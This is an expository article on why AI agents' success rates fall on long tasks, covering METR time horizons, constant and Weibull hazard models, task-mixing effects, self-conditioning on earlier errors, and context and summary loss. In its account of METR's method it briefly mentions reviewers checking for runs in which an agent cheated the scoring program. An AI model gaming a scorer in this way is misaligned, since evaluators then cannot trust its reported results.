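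The assumption that nothing corrects an error suits actions that take effect at once and are hard to reverse, such as a payment to a stranger. It fits much less well when a program can check each step before the agent continues. Miranda gives the example of Lean, whose type-checker accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof, so the AI can go back and try again. If such a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, an agent with p = 0.99 performs as if p were 0.999, and its 50 per cent length rises from 69 steps to 693. Miranda proposes testing whether a model in which runs can go off course and return fits real success rates better than (1 − e)^n, but does not yet report results.

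Every step is necessary when an agent keeps a running total, since one wrong addition makes the final figure wrong unless another error happens to cancel it. In most office work, some steps matter much less. An agent might search the wrong folder before finding a purchase order, without affecting the ledger entry. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* allows for this by counting an output as acceptable if it lies within a set distance of the correct one. For code, that distance could be the number of failed tests. At a per-step success rate of p = 0.99, a 200-step task that allows no errors succeeds 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if it allows one error and 86 per cent if it allows three.

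Some critics of horizon measures go further and object that software work does not require every step to succeed. They argue that a program grows by additions, and that a programmer who improves it more often than she damages it will make progress however long she works. Suppose that 60 per cent of an agent's changes make a program better by one unit and 40 per cent make it worse by one unit. After 200 changes, the program is about 40 units better on average, although the chance that every change was an improvement, 0.6^200, is practically zero.

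This is a good objection to applying p^t to software work as a whole, but the alternative has its own assumptions. It treats harmful changes as no larger than helpful ones, whereas a single change that deletes customers' data could outweigh hundreds of improvements. It also assumes that damage does not make later work harder. Agents' success on EvoClaw dropped steeply when they moved from isolated tasks to continuous work, which gives some reason to doubt this. Parts of software work are also chains in which every step must succeed. To release a new version, for instance, a team may have to build it, convert the old database and switch users over, and a failure at any stage stops the release.

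### Using the formula as a baseline

The formula is most useful as a baseline for judging real runs. Testers can measure p, how often an agent gets a step right when every earlier step was right, and compare p^t with the share of t-step tasks the agent completes. If the agent does worse than the baseline, its accuracy probably falls as the run goes on. If it does better, it may be correcting errors, some errors may not prevent success, or errors may be concentrated in certain runs.

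The success rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose an agent with an average p of 0.99 completes 40 per cent of its 200-step tasks instead of the predicted 13 per cent. Each task might tolerate one error, or the agent might repair slightly more than half of its errors. The agent might also make no errors on about 37 per cent of the tasks, because they are easy, and make all its errors on the rest.

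All three explanations fit the result at 200 steps, but they lead to very different predictions for tasks ten times as long. If a task can still succeed with one error but not two, almost none of the 2,000-step tasks will succeed. If the agent repairs errors at the same rate as before, about one in 10,000 will. If 37 per cent of the tasks are still easy at that length, about 37 per cent will. To find out which prediction to trust, the testers would have to run some of the longer tasks or examine where the agent made errors and what happened after each one.

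## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls as work goes on

The formula p^t assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. Long tasks are more feasible than the formula predicts if the hazard rate falls as work goes on, and less feasible if it rises. Analyses of METR's data suggest that it falls, but three studies from 2026 report that agents get worse as tasks get longer, in ways that suggest it rises.

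### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents on about 230 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each agent attempts every task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.

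METR fits a curve to each agent's results, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which makes the 80 per cent horizon h × (1/4)^(1/β). This formula requires natural logarithms, although METR writes the model with "log" and no base. A β fitted with base-2 logarithms must be divided by 0.693 before it is used in the formula.

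The table gives values and 95 per cent confidence intervals from METR's data file as of October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces. The last column is the 80 per cent horizon divided by the 50 per cent horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 0.19 |
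| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 0.10 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limit lies. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

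In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The values in the table come from the older set of tasks.

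METR warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A horizon also doesn't apply to a set of short, separate tasks just because their hours add up to it. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand different people could each solve one. By that rule, entering 900 invoices is a six-minute task done 900 times. Only the connected parts of the supplier accounts, such as tracing a mismatch through several months of payments, would count as long tasks.

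The tasks are also tidier than most office work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart does. This limits what we can infer from the curves about deployed agents, but it doesn't settle whether the hazard rate rises or falls.

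### The constant-hazard model

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule to explain METR's results, in which each agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the chance halves every time the task gets longer by one 50 per cent horizon, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life.

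Under the model, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50 per cent horizon, so the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about 1/69 of it. In METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. That was close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. The three later models in the table have ratios between 0.10 and 0.19, which fit much less well.

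A low ratio means that an agent fails more short tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict from its 50 per cent horizon. Part of the discrepancy comes from METR's choice of curve. The curve can predict near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten its slope, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one. To measure the effect, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Despite the better record, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which raised the ratio to more than 0.22.

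Errors in the task lengths also distort the ratio. METR estimates that four in five individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that this noise pushes the 80 per cent horizons down. METR also points out that both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so the 80 per cent horizon isn't an independent measurement. Improving an agent's results on very long tasks can therefore lower its 80 per cent horizon.

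Ord noticed a different pattern in the human results. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded at about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 per cent. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the pattern may arise because the human curve combines people of different abilities. The weaker ones already fail on short tasks, and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

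### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data in early 2026 with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or bed in. It adds one number, the shape k, to Ord's model:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a bearing that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton found values of k of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans.

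In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that he changed his mind because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks that the hazard rate for AI agents probably falls as a task goes on.

The difference matters most far from the 50 per cent horizon. The table compares three shapes for an agent whose 50 per cent horizon is 10 hours.

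| | Constant hazard (shape 1) | Shape 0.6, typical of models | Shape 0.37, as for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a shape of 0.6, the hazard rate is about 10 per cent an hour at the one-hour mark and 4 per cent an hour at the ten-hour mark, whereas a constant rate would be 7 per cent throughout. A falling hazard rate therefore helps someone who wants to attempt a 40-hour task and can discard a failed attempt, but it hurts a firm that needs 99 per cent success, because more of the failures occur on short tasks for the same 50 per cent horizon.

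It also changes how long the firm might have to wait. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50 per cent horizon has to double about six times before the 99 per cent horizon is as long as the 50 per cent horizon is now. With a shape of 0.6, it has to double about ten times. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, six doublings would take three and a half years and ten would take nearly six. A shorter doubling time would reduce both waits in proportion.

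This calculation assumes that the shape stays the same as the horizon grows, and so far it roughly has. Hamilton found that newer models had a lower hazard rate at every length but much the same shape. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to be an exception because its 50 per cent horizon was excellent but its 80 per cent horizon was only average, which is the pattern a lower shape parameter would produce. However, its fitted shape was similar to that of other models, which he said puzzled him. With so few tasks, estimates of a single model's shape are very uncertain.

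The far ends of the curve are even more uncertain. Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data almost as well as METR's curve, but according to Ord it puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the length. METR later compared a range of curves by using them to predict an agent's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A version of METR's own curve with one slope shared by all models did best, and the Weibull was among several that did nearly as well. Nobody has enough good tasks to measure 99 per cent horizons, so the ones in the table only illustrate what each curve's shape implies.

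METR's curve is hard to check at the long end because the task set lacks tasks over 30 hours. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve gives a 20 per cent chance of success on a task that would take a person 120 hours, a prediction that no task in the set can test.

### Why a falling curve need not mean safer runs

The curves are based only on the length of each task and whether each attempt succeeded. They compare different tasks and do not follow any run from beginning to end, so a falling "hazard" does not mean that anyone observed agents failing less often as they worked.

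Suppose an agent starts 1,000 very long tasks. Half are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard rate of 1.0 per hour.

| Hours of work | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Average hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 370 | 25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 303 | 3 | 0.11 |

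The average hazard rate falls from 0.55 to 0.16 in three hours because most of the hard tasks have failed and dropped out of the average, even though no run has become safer. Plotting success against length for tasks of different lengths, as METR does, produces the same effect. In this mix, 64 per cent of one-hour tasks succeed. A constant hazard rate would then predict 26 per cent success on three-hour tasks, but 40 per cent succeed, which looks like a falling hazard rate.

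Ord raised this possibility in his first essay, noting that the hazard rate could be constant for every task without appearing constant in the aggregate. METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on each task, six attempts would all have ended the same way on only about 3 per cent of them. Tasks of similar length must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the agent, so mixing must account for at least part of the fall.

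Human time may also be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR's model assumes. Between 2 and 30 minutes, success barely falls as tasks get longer, so the hazard rate per human minute appears to be close to zero. The extra 28 minutes could simply consist of work that slows people down but isn't difficult for a machine, such as typing or looking up commands.

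A run that has gone well for three hours is still more likely to succeed than a new one. In the example, 370 of the 395 tasks still going are easy, so a task that has lasted this long has a 94 per cent chance of being easy. But the good record is evidence about the task, so it loses its value when the task changes. If the firm's agent handles three weeks of invoices without a mistake, the firm's suppliers are probably ones the agent can deal with. That record is little help in predicting how the agent will handle a new supplier that bills in another currency, and it is no reason to think the agent has become more careful with practice.

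### Three studies of decline with length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran the largest of the three studies, *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. In the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3 per cent on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8 per cent on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5 per cent on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1 per cent on longer ones.

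The decline depended heavily on the type of work. The weighted share of subtasks completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to scores on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored within about a percentage point of each other on the shortest tasks, but 54.5 and 34.3 per cent on the longest.

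Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if each step had a constant, independent chance of error. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long. With a constant chance of error, Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks, would have completed 0.758^4, or 33 per cent, of long ones, but it completed only 22.2 per cent. Mistral Nemo also completed fewer medium tasks than predicted.

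Their full results don't support the conclusion. On long tasks, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than the same calculation predicts. A factor of four is also too small if length is measured in human time, because every long task takes at least six times as long as any short one. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than a constant hazard rate predicts. Measured in human time, the study's results suggest a falling hazard rate, much like METR's data.

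Another of their findings suggests why. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed the first subtask rose from 1 per cent on the shortest tasks to 25 per cent on the longest. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign that an agent that makes one error tends to persist in it. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has not been degraded by a long run. A simpler reading is that the longer tasks were harder from the outset, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The harness also capped the number of steps and limited each run to 120,000 input tokens, so some long runs may have failed because they reached one of these limits.

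Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by deliberately lengthening tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They extended tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check before a file operation, or by joining several tasks into one. Each level includes the tasks from the level below, plus some longer ones. The study includes more than 3,100 runs, and its performance curves compare GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

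In all four areas, success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, but that length varied. Success on web tasks collapsed almost at once and success on robot tasks fell steeply with the smallest extension, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up moderately well until later. The later collapses are more informative about the hazard rate. If the rate were constant, each equal extension would remove the same proportion of the remaining successes, so the largest drop in percentage points would come first. A plateau followed by a sharp fall therefore requires a rising hazard rate or a limit that the agent suddenly reaches.

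The evidence is weaker than it looks because the levels don't all add the same amount of work. An extra level might add one or two permission checks to an operating-system task but two or three filtering operations to a database task. Joining tasks also adds new kinds of work, such as switching between goals and checking that the second task hasn't disturbed the first. If the later additions are harder than the earlier ones, the success rate could drop sharply even though the agent is no more likely to fail at any given kind of step.

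### A geometric law and its projections

The third study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), has the most direct evidence about what happens inside a run. Mittal tested nine models on four artificial tasks that could last from 2 to 32 steps, and analysed 10,664 runs. Three of the tasks give the agent a list of operations to carry out, such as updating account balances or editing a string. In the fourth, the agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, and inspecting each node reveals only the next.

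Mittal compared three curves for each of the 36 pairs of model and task. The p^t formula, which Mittal writes as r^H, fit best in 28 pairs, so most pairs are consistent with a constant hazard rate. The other eight fit a threshold curve better, with near-perfect results up to some length and then a collapse.

Mittal nevertheless argues that the hazard rate rises, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But this average includes the steps after an agent's first mistake, so it can fall even if the hazard rate is constant. A wrong account balance makes the later balances wrong too, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Suppose that an agent with no mistakes so far has a 5 per cent chance of making one at each step, and that every step after the first mistake is wrong. Over 12 steps, its accuracy would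 average 88 per cent in the first third and 58 per cent in the last. To measure the hazard rate at a given step, one has to count only the runs that were free of error before it.

The hidden chain task is better evidence that the risk of failure rises. Qwen2.5-72B followed chains of 2 and 4 links every time and chains of 8 links 87 per cent of the time. At a constant hazard rate, it would have followed chains of 16 links about three quarters of the time, but it did so only 13 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67 per cent at 8 links to zero at 16, where a constant rate would give about 44 per cent. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the task is artificial, and the models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are all from earlier generations.

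Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In one version of the list tasks, the agent saw only a shortened history, and its success fell more steeply as tasks got longer than it did with the full history. When the agent received all the operations in a single message, success started lower and fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline. The comparison shows that cutting the history can make the decline steeper, but the shortened version removed the agent's own earlier work along with the excess text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of context length.

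The study's final projections seem to contradict its own law. Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42 per cent at 8 steps, 36 per cent at 15, 33 per cent at 20, 30 per cent at 30 and 24 per cent at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2 per cent, and 0.61^100 is practically zero.

Mittal gives no formula for the projections, but averaging in a different order could explain them. If one calculates r^H for each pair of model and task before averaging, the pairs that almost never err dominate the average at long lengths. For example, suppose that 24 per cent of the pairs make no errors, 28 per cent get 94.5 per cent of steps right, and 48 per cent get 21 per cent right. The average r is then 0.61, and average success at the five lengths is 42, 36, 33, 29 and 24 per cent, which matches the projections to within a point. On this reading, the 24 per cent at 100 steps is roughly the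 share of pairs in which the model almost never errs, not a forecast for any particular agent, and the slow decline comes from the same mixing that makes the hazard rate appear to fall in METR's data.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the conflict comes from confusing the success rate with the hazard rate. The success rate falls as tasks get longer under all of these curves, even those with a falling hazard rate, so a report that agents do worse on longer tasks is compatible with Hamilton's result. Khanal and colleagues' figures even support Hamilton's result, provided that task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

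When researchers compare separate tasks that happen to differ in length, the hazard rate appears to fall. When they add more of one kind of work, the rate looks roughly constant in most of Mittal's tests and seems to rise on the hidden chain and in parts of HORIZON. Sinha and colleagues' results also point to a rising rate, since accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the first, even with a correct history. The two patterns are compatible, because if easy and hard tasks differ enough, the average hazard rate across tasks will fall even while the risk within each run slowly rises.

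A direct test would run an agent many times on the same long tasks and record the step at which each run first went wrong. The testers could then calculate a hazard rate for each task, which would remove the effect of mixing tasks. They would also have to count steps or actions instead of the minutes a human would need, and give the agent a large enough budget that no run ended because the budget ran out.

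Until someone does this with current agents, the invoice firm shouldn't use METR's falling curve to justify checking less often in the third month than in the first. The curve comes from tasks that each started fresh, but in the third month the agent is working from a ledger that contains all its mistakes from the first two.

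## How one mistake leads to others

A mistake can affect an agent's later steps in several ways. If the agent enters an invoice under the wrong supplier, the entry may stay in the context, where the model reads it as part of the record it is continuing. Each further invoice lengthens the context, which can itself lower accuracy. If the agent saves a note that the unpaid supplier has nothing outstanding, later sessions start from that false information without seeing the search that produced it. When the context fills up, the harness may replace the oldest part with a summary, and an instruction from the first day is lost if the summary omits it. By the third month, the run may also be unlike anything in the model's training.

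A long context, a lost instruction or unfamiliar conditions can cause an agent's first mistake. The agent's own errors and false notes can cause only later mistakes, which limits how much of a falling success rate they can explain.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote down the new total. The model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), so it only had to carry out the plan.

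The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The first turn is a generous baseline, however, because the total starts at zero and the model needs only a lookup, while every later turn also requires addition.

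They also measured turn accuracy, which counts an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. All these histories had the same format and number of turns, so context length could not explain differences in accuracy between them.

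At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even after a fully correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so scale largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns. Their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors.

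The researchers argue that this happens because training teaches a model to continue its context in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is likely to be followed by more wrong sums. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, so developers cannot simply train it away.

### Models that reason before answering

Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may reward getting the task right over continuing the text. They also suggest that removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the harness does, may let the model reason afresh each turn. The models' reasoning did not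 refer back to their earlier answers.

Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first but used up its context sooner. It hardly helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns helped a great deal, because the latest total contains everything needed for the next one. Invoice work is different, because an agent that sees only last week's invoices cannot recognise a copy of one from last month.

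Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step had the same chance of error and no errors were corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,750 steps.

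The 2,176 steps all occurred within one turn, so they are evidence of accurate execution but not of resistance to earlier wrong answers. The evidence for that resistance comes only from Qwen3, on a task where the model could ignore its old answers and add up the original words again. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier can't undo the payment by recalculating.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation before models tackled spatial-reasoning problems, and concludes that such errors can mislead a model even on problems it was confident about. It bases this on the correlation between a model's accuracy on each problem with and without the errors. When the errors appeared as the model's own earlier turns, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Susceptibility therefore seems to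 vary widely between models, although the correlation only measures whether the same problems stay easy, not how far accuracy falls.

Even the newest models do worse on tasks with more steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D worlds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 declined similarly in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra declined least in another harness, Codex CLI. These results do not isolate the effect of self-conditioning, because a world with more stages also has more parts that must work together.

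To estimate roughly how often self-conditioning matters in realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective. An agent that keeps rewording a hopeless search may be copying its own past behaviour, or it may be unable to find a better approach.

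### Long contexts and lost counts

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a task much closer to the firm's. Qwen3-8B, a small model with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately and calculated a true hazard rate for each kind of error.

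In 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 per cent of steps in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. Some duplicates now repeated a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model missed 28 of those 160. It also reported 39 of 3,740 new records as duplicates, compared with one such error in the first half. Duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back were no harder to spot than before. The hazard rate for duplicates therefore rose within a run, probably because the model had more records to compare and further to look back. An agent like this one would get worse at catching repeated invoices as the firm accumulated more of them.

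Extra text caused a different kind of error. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, and nearly two thirds of all the counts were wrong, though it still copied codes and added numbers about as well as before. A list of the codes already seen, meant to help, reduced errors on duplicates but also led to miscounts in every run. The prompts always fit within the model's context limit, so the harness never truncated them. Serval also cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that length alone lowers performance, even if the added text is blank space.

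The model kept count in the plain version because it wrote the count down at every step and could copy it forward. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, tested models without that help. They gave 126 language model variants a row of identical symbols, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked for the total without letting them use tools. They lengthened the row until the average error over 16 trials reached 5 per cent of the length.

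Every model failed far below its advertised context limit, usually abruptly. A model would count accurately up to some length and then jump to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. About 5 per cent of all outputs contained no valid number. In Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items, Dai and Fan found an internal signal that rose linearly with the count but stopped doing so where the answers failed. They conclude that models step through a limited supply of count-like internal states and start guessing when these run out.

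Each trial was a single question with a single answer, so no earlier wrong answers could mislead the model. A model can therefore reach a sudden limit without self-conditioning, which is one way to get the plateau and collapse that Wang, Bai and colleagues saw in HORIZON.

Reasoning hardly helped in this test, and some reasoning variants did worse than their plain counterparts, although reasoning extended the running sum from a few steps to hundreds or thousands. A plausible explanation is that a model can write out the words in the running sum and tick them off because they differ from one another, but it easily loses its place in a row of identical symbols. An agent with access to a program could count the symbols exactly, but the result suggests that it may miscount quantities it tracks without one, such as how many reminders it has already sent.

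### Notes and summaries

Serval also tested how an error persists. At about step 100 in each run, he changed the model's own last line so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a program stated the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The model evidently relied on whatever its record contained unless an outside source corrected it. This correction is hard to use in practice because it requires a program that already has the right answer.

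Saved notes can preserve a false belief in the same way, and for longer, since they outlast the context. They may also do more harm than good even when they are accurate. One of the two harnesses that Khanal and colleagues tested let the agent write notes to itself and added all of them to every later input. No model completed more of its longer tasks with the notes than without them. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58, while the scores of six of the ten models changed by 0.03 or less. Khanal and colleagues attribute the declines to the steps and context that the notes used up. They did not check whether the notes were true, so the result does not measure how much harm false notes do.

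Unlike a false note, a summary can do harm by omission. Suppose the firm tells the agent on the first day to telephone a supplier before accepting new bank details. Six weeks later, the harness compresses the early messages into a page that lists the open invoices but not this rule. From then on, the agent works without the rule, and each of its steps can look correct given what it knows. Rereading the summary will not reveal the omission, because nothing on the page is false.

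Summaries are still attractive because they keep the context short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) is based on the hypothesis that a model behaves better with a short context than with the same context plus a lot of extra text. If so, a model working from a short context can serve as its own teacher, and training can aim for summaries that preserve that behaviour. The summary must keep whatever later steps will need, which is hard to judge when a rule may not apply for weeks.

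Repeating the rules at every step as a safeguard backfired in Serval's ledger task. In all eight runs where he did this, the model made an error on duplicates within the first 25 steps. A larger model might cope better. Putting a rule like the telephone check into the payment software would be safer, because the rule would then not depend on the context.

### What dependence does to the success rate

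Let h₁ be the chance of a mistake at the first step, h₂ the chance at the second step if the first was right, and so on. The chance of a run of n steps with no mistakes is then exactly

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

As with p^t, every term applies to a run with no errors so far. Self-conditioning, however strong, therefore cannot change the chance of an error-free run, but it does change how bad a run becomes after its first error.

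The table compares three agents on a 200-step task. The first agent's mistakes are independent of one another. The second has the same error rate until its first mistake, then is ten times as likely to err at every later step. The third also becomes ten times as likely to err after its first mistake, but its starting rate is low enough that it makes as many mistakes on average as the first.

| | Independent mistakes | Ten times likelier after the first | Ten times likelier, same average as independent |
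|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake per step, before the first | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a mistake per step, after the first | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average number of mistakes | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 13% | 13% | 54% |
| Chance of three mistakes or fewer | 86% | 18% | 73% |

The first two agents are equally good when a single mistake ruins the task, but the second is far worse when the task can still succeed after three mistakes. The third agent has by far the most runs without a mistake, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs.

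The same reasoning applies to the running sum. Within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B fell below 50 per cent on a measure that counts only runs without a mistake, so it must have averaged less than about 95.5 per cent accuracy per turn in runs that were still perfect. Self-conditioning played no part in that fall because the model had not yet made a mistake in those runs. The extra addition after the first turn and the growing context are more likely causes. Self-conditioning can explain only the further drop in turn accuracy, which includes turns that follow a mistake.

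It also undermines a central claim in *Beyond pass@1*. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts because errors are positively correlated, meaning that a confused agent tends to stay confused. In an appendix they derive an upper limit on the chance that every step succeeds, and this limit falls further below the independent case as the correlation grows. The correlation term has the wrong sign. Suppose each of two steps fails in 10 per cent of runs. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed in 81 per cent of runs. If they are correlated, so that both steps fail together in 5 per cent of runs instead of 1, both succeed in 100 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 85 per cent.

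An agent that persists in its errors will succeed less often than one that repairs them. This does not support the claim, because the constant-error formula already treats every mistake as fatal, so persistence can bring the success rate down to what the formula predicts but no lower. For the rate to fall further, agents would have to make first mistakes at a higher rate on long tasks than on short ones, or repair a smaller share of their mistakes. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than Khanal and colleagues' own calculation predicts, so there is little excess decline to explain.

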